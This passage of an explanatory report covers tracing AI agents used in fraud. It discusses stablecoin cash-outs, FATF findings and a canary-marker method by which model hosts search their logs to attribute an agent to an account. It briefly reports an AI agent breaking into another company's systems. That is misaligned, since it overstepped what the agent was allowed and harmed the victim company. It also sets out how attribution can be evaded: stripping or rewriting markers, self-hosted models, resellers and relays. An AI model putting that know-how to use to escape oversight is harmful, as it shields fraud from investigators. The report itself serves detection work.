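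New addresses are a problem for the lenient rule. If the fraudster created address B this morning, it won't be on any deny list yet, and coins can leave before anyone adds it. The authors expect criminals to change wallets and use mixers, and suggest that the score could account for these patterns. The rule would also have to deal with unwanted payments, because the owner of a self-hosted wallet usually can't stop a stranger from sending tainted coins to it. A malicious sender could lower an honest agent's score this way.

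Any check at this point depends on where people go to cash out. FATF reports that criminals often use unlicensed brokers, who may ask for no identification and have no reason to respect a score. But a careful exchange can discover more than a name. An Indian crypto firm noticed customers who received stablecoins, sold them immediately and withdrew the rupees. Their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had logged in from the same device. An investigation found that people working in scam centres there were sending their pay home. Similarly, an exchange might notice that orders from a thousand customers all came from Delta's servers.

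Some agents may never need to cash out. An agent that sells data for stablecoins could spend them on its own computing, and if the data buyer and the computing provider both used self-hosted wallets, the payments might not pass through any obliged entity. FATF wants countries to monitor whether people increasingly buy goods and services with stablecoins without converting them. It has seen criminals do so but has little data on how common it is in general.

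### Tracing an agent through its model host

An agent that avoids exchanges may still depend on a company that runs its AI model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that company's records to trace an agent to the account that pays for its model. At present, the victim can usually see what the agent did but not which company hosts its model. The host has a log of the model's inputs and outputs but usually doesn't know about the victim. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the attack traffic did not identify OpenAI. The two companies made the connection only when they brought their separate investigations together.

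Their solution is to put a recognisable marker, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. Suppose the fraudster who took Mara's money uses an agent to answer messages from victims:

1. The police, or another authorised body, send the agent a message containing an invented case number that appears nowhere else.
2. They record when the agent read the message.
3. They ask model hosts to search their logs for the case number within a few moments of that time.
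4. The host whose model processed the message finds the number and the account that sent it.
5. The host can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the police the account details if the law allows.

This works well with an operator who isn't trying to hide. In the tests, the search found every invented code that reached the model. But ordinary software can remove a code before it reaches the model, for example by summarising a web page. So the researchers developed a second type of marker based on meaning or style, such as a combination of topics and moods in a conversation. Each trait is common on its own, so the host looks for sessions that contain several of the chosen traits.

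When a marked conversation contained five traits and a match required at least three, the method recognised 96.4 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones. That error rate would be a serious problem for a busy host, because if 10,000 conversations were active at the time, about 150 unmarked ones would match. Using nine traits and requiring six reduced the wrong matches to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 in 10,000, but the method then missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. The researchers therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for people to review.

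The conversations were synthetic, and the tests did not include agents that make payments. An operator who rewrites everything the agent reads can weaken the match, though in the tests this also tended to make the agent worse at its job. The method works only if the agent is still running and reads something the police can influence.

A blockchain payment might provide a marker without anyone having to plant one. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long and unusual piece of the model's input can serve as a marker, and a blockchain address is both long and unusual. If Mara's agent gave address B to its model shortly before paying, the host could search its logs for the address around the time of the transaction. This could help attribute past payments if the host had kept its logs. Nobody has reported testing it, and it would fail if the agent's software replaced addresses with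 labels such as "lender 3" before sending the input to the model.

A match leads to an account, not necessarily to a person. FATF's standards do not require a company to identify its customers merely because it hosts a model, so the account may list a false name and a stolen payment card. In Mara's case, a match would lead only as far as Delta.

The agent may also reach the model through other companies. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes cloud platforms and services that resell access to models from many developers, and relays that pass requests on under a different web address. The model company may then know only the reseller, and the police would have to ask the reseller which customer sent the request. Most agents let users switch between these routes by changing one setting.

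The method works only if a host keeps logs and is willing or obliged to search them. If an agent runs on a model that its operator has downloaded, there is no outside host to ask. If such an agent also earned and spent its money through self-hosted wallets, it could operate without dealing with any company required to find out who was behind it.
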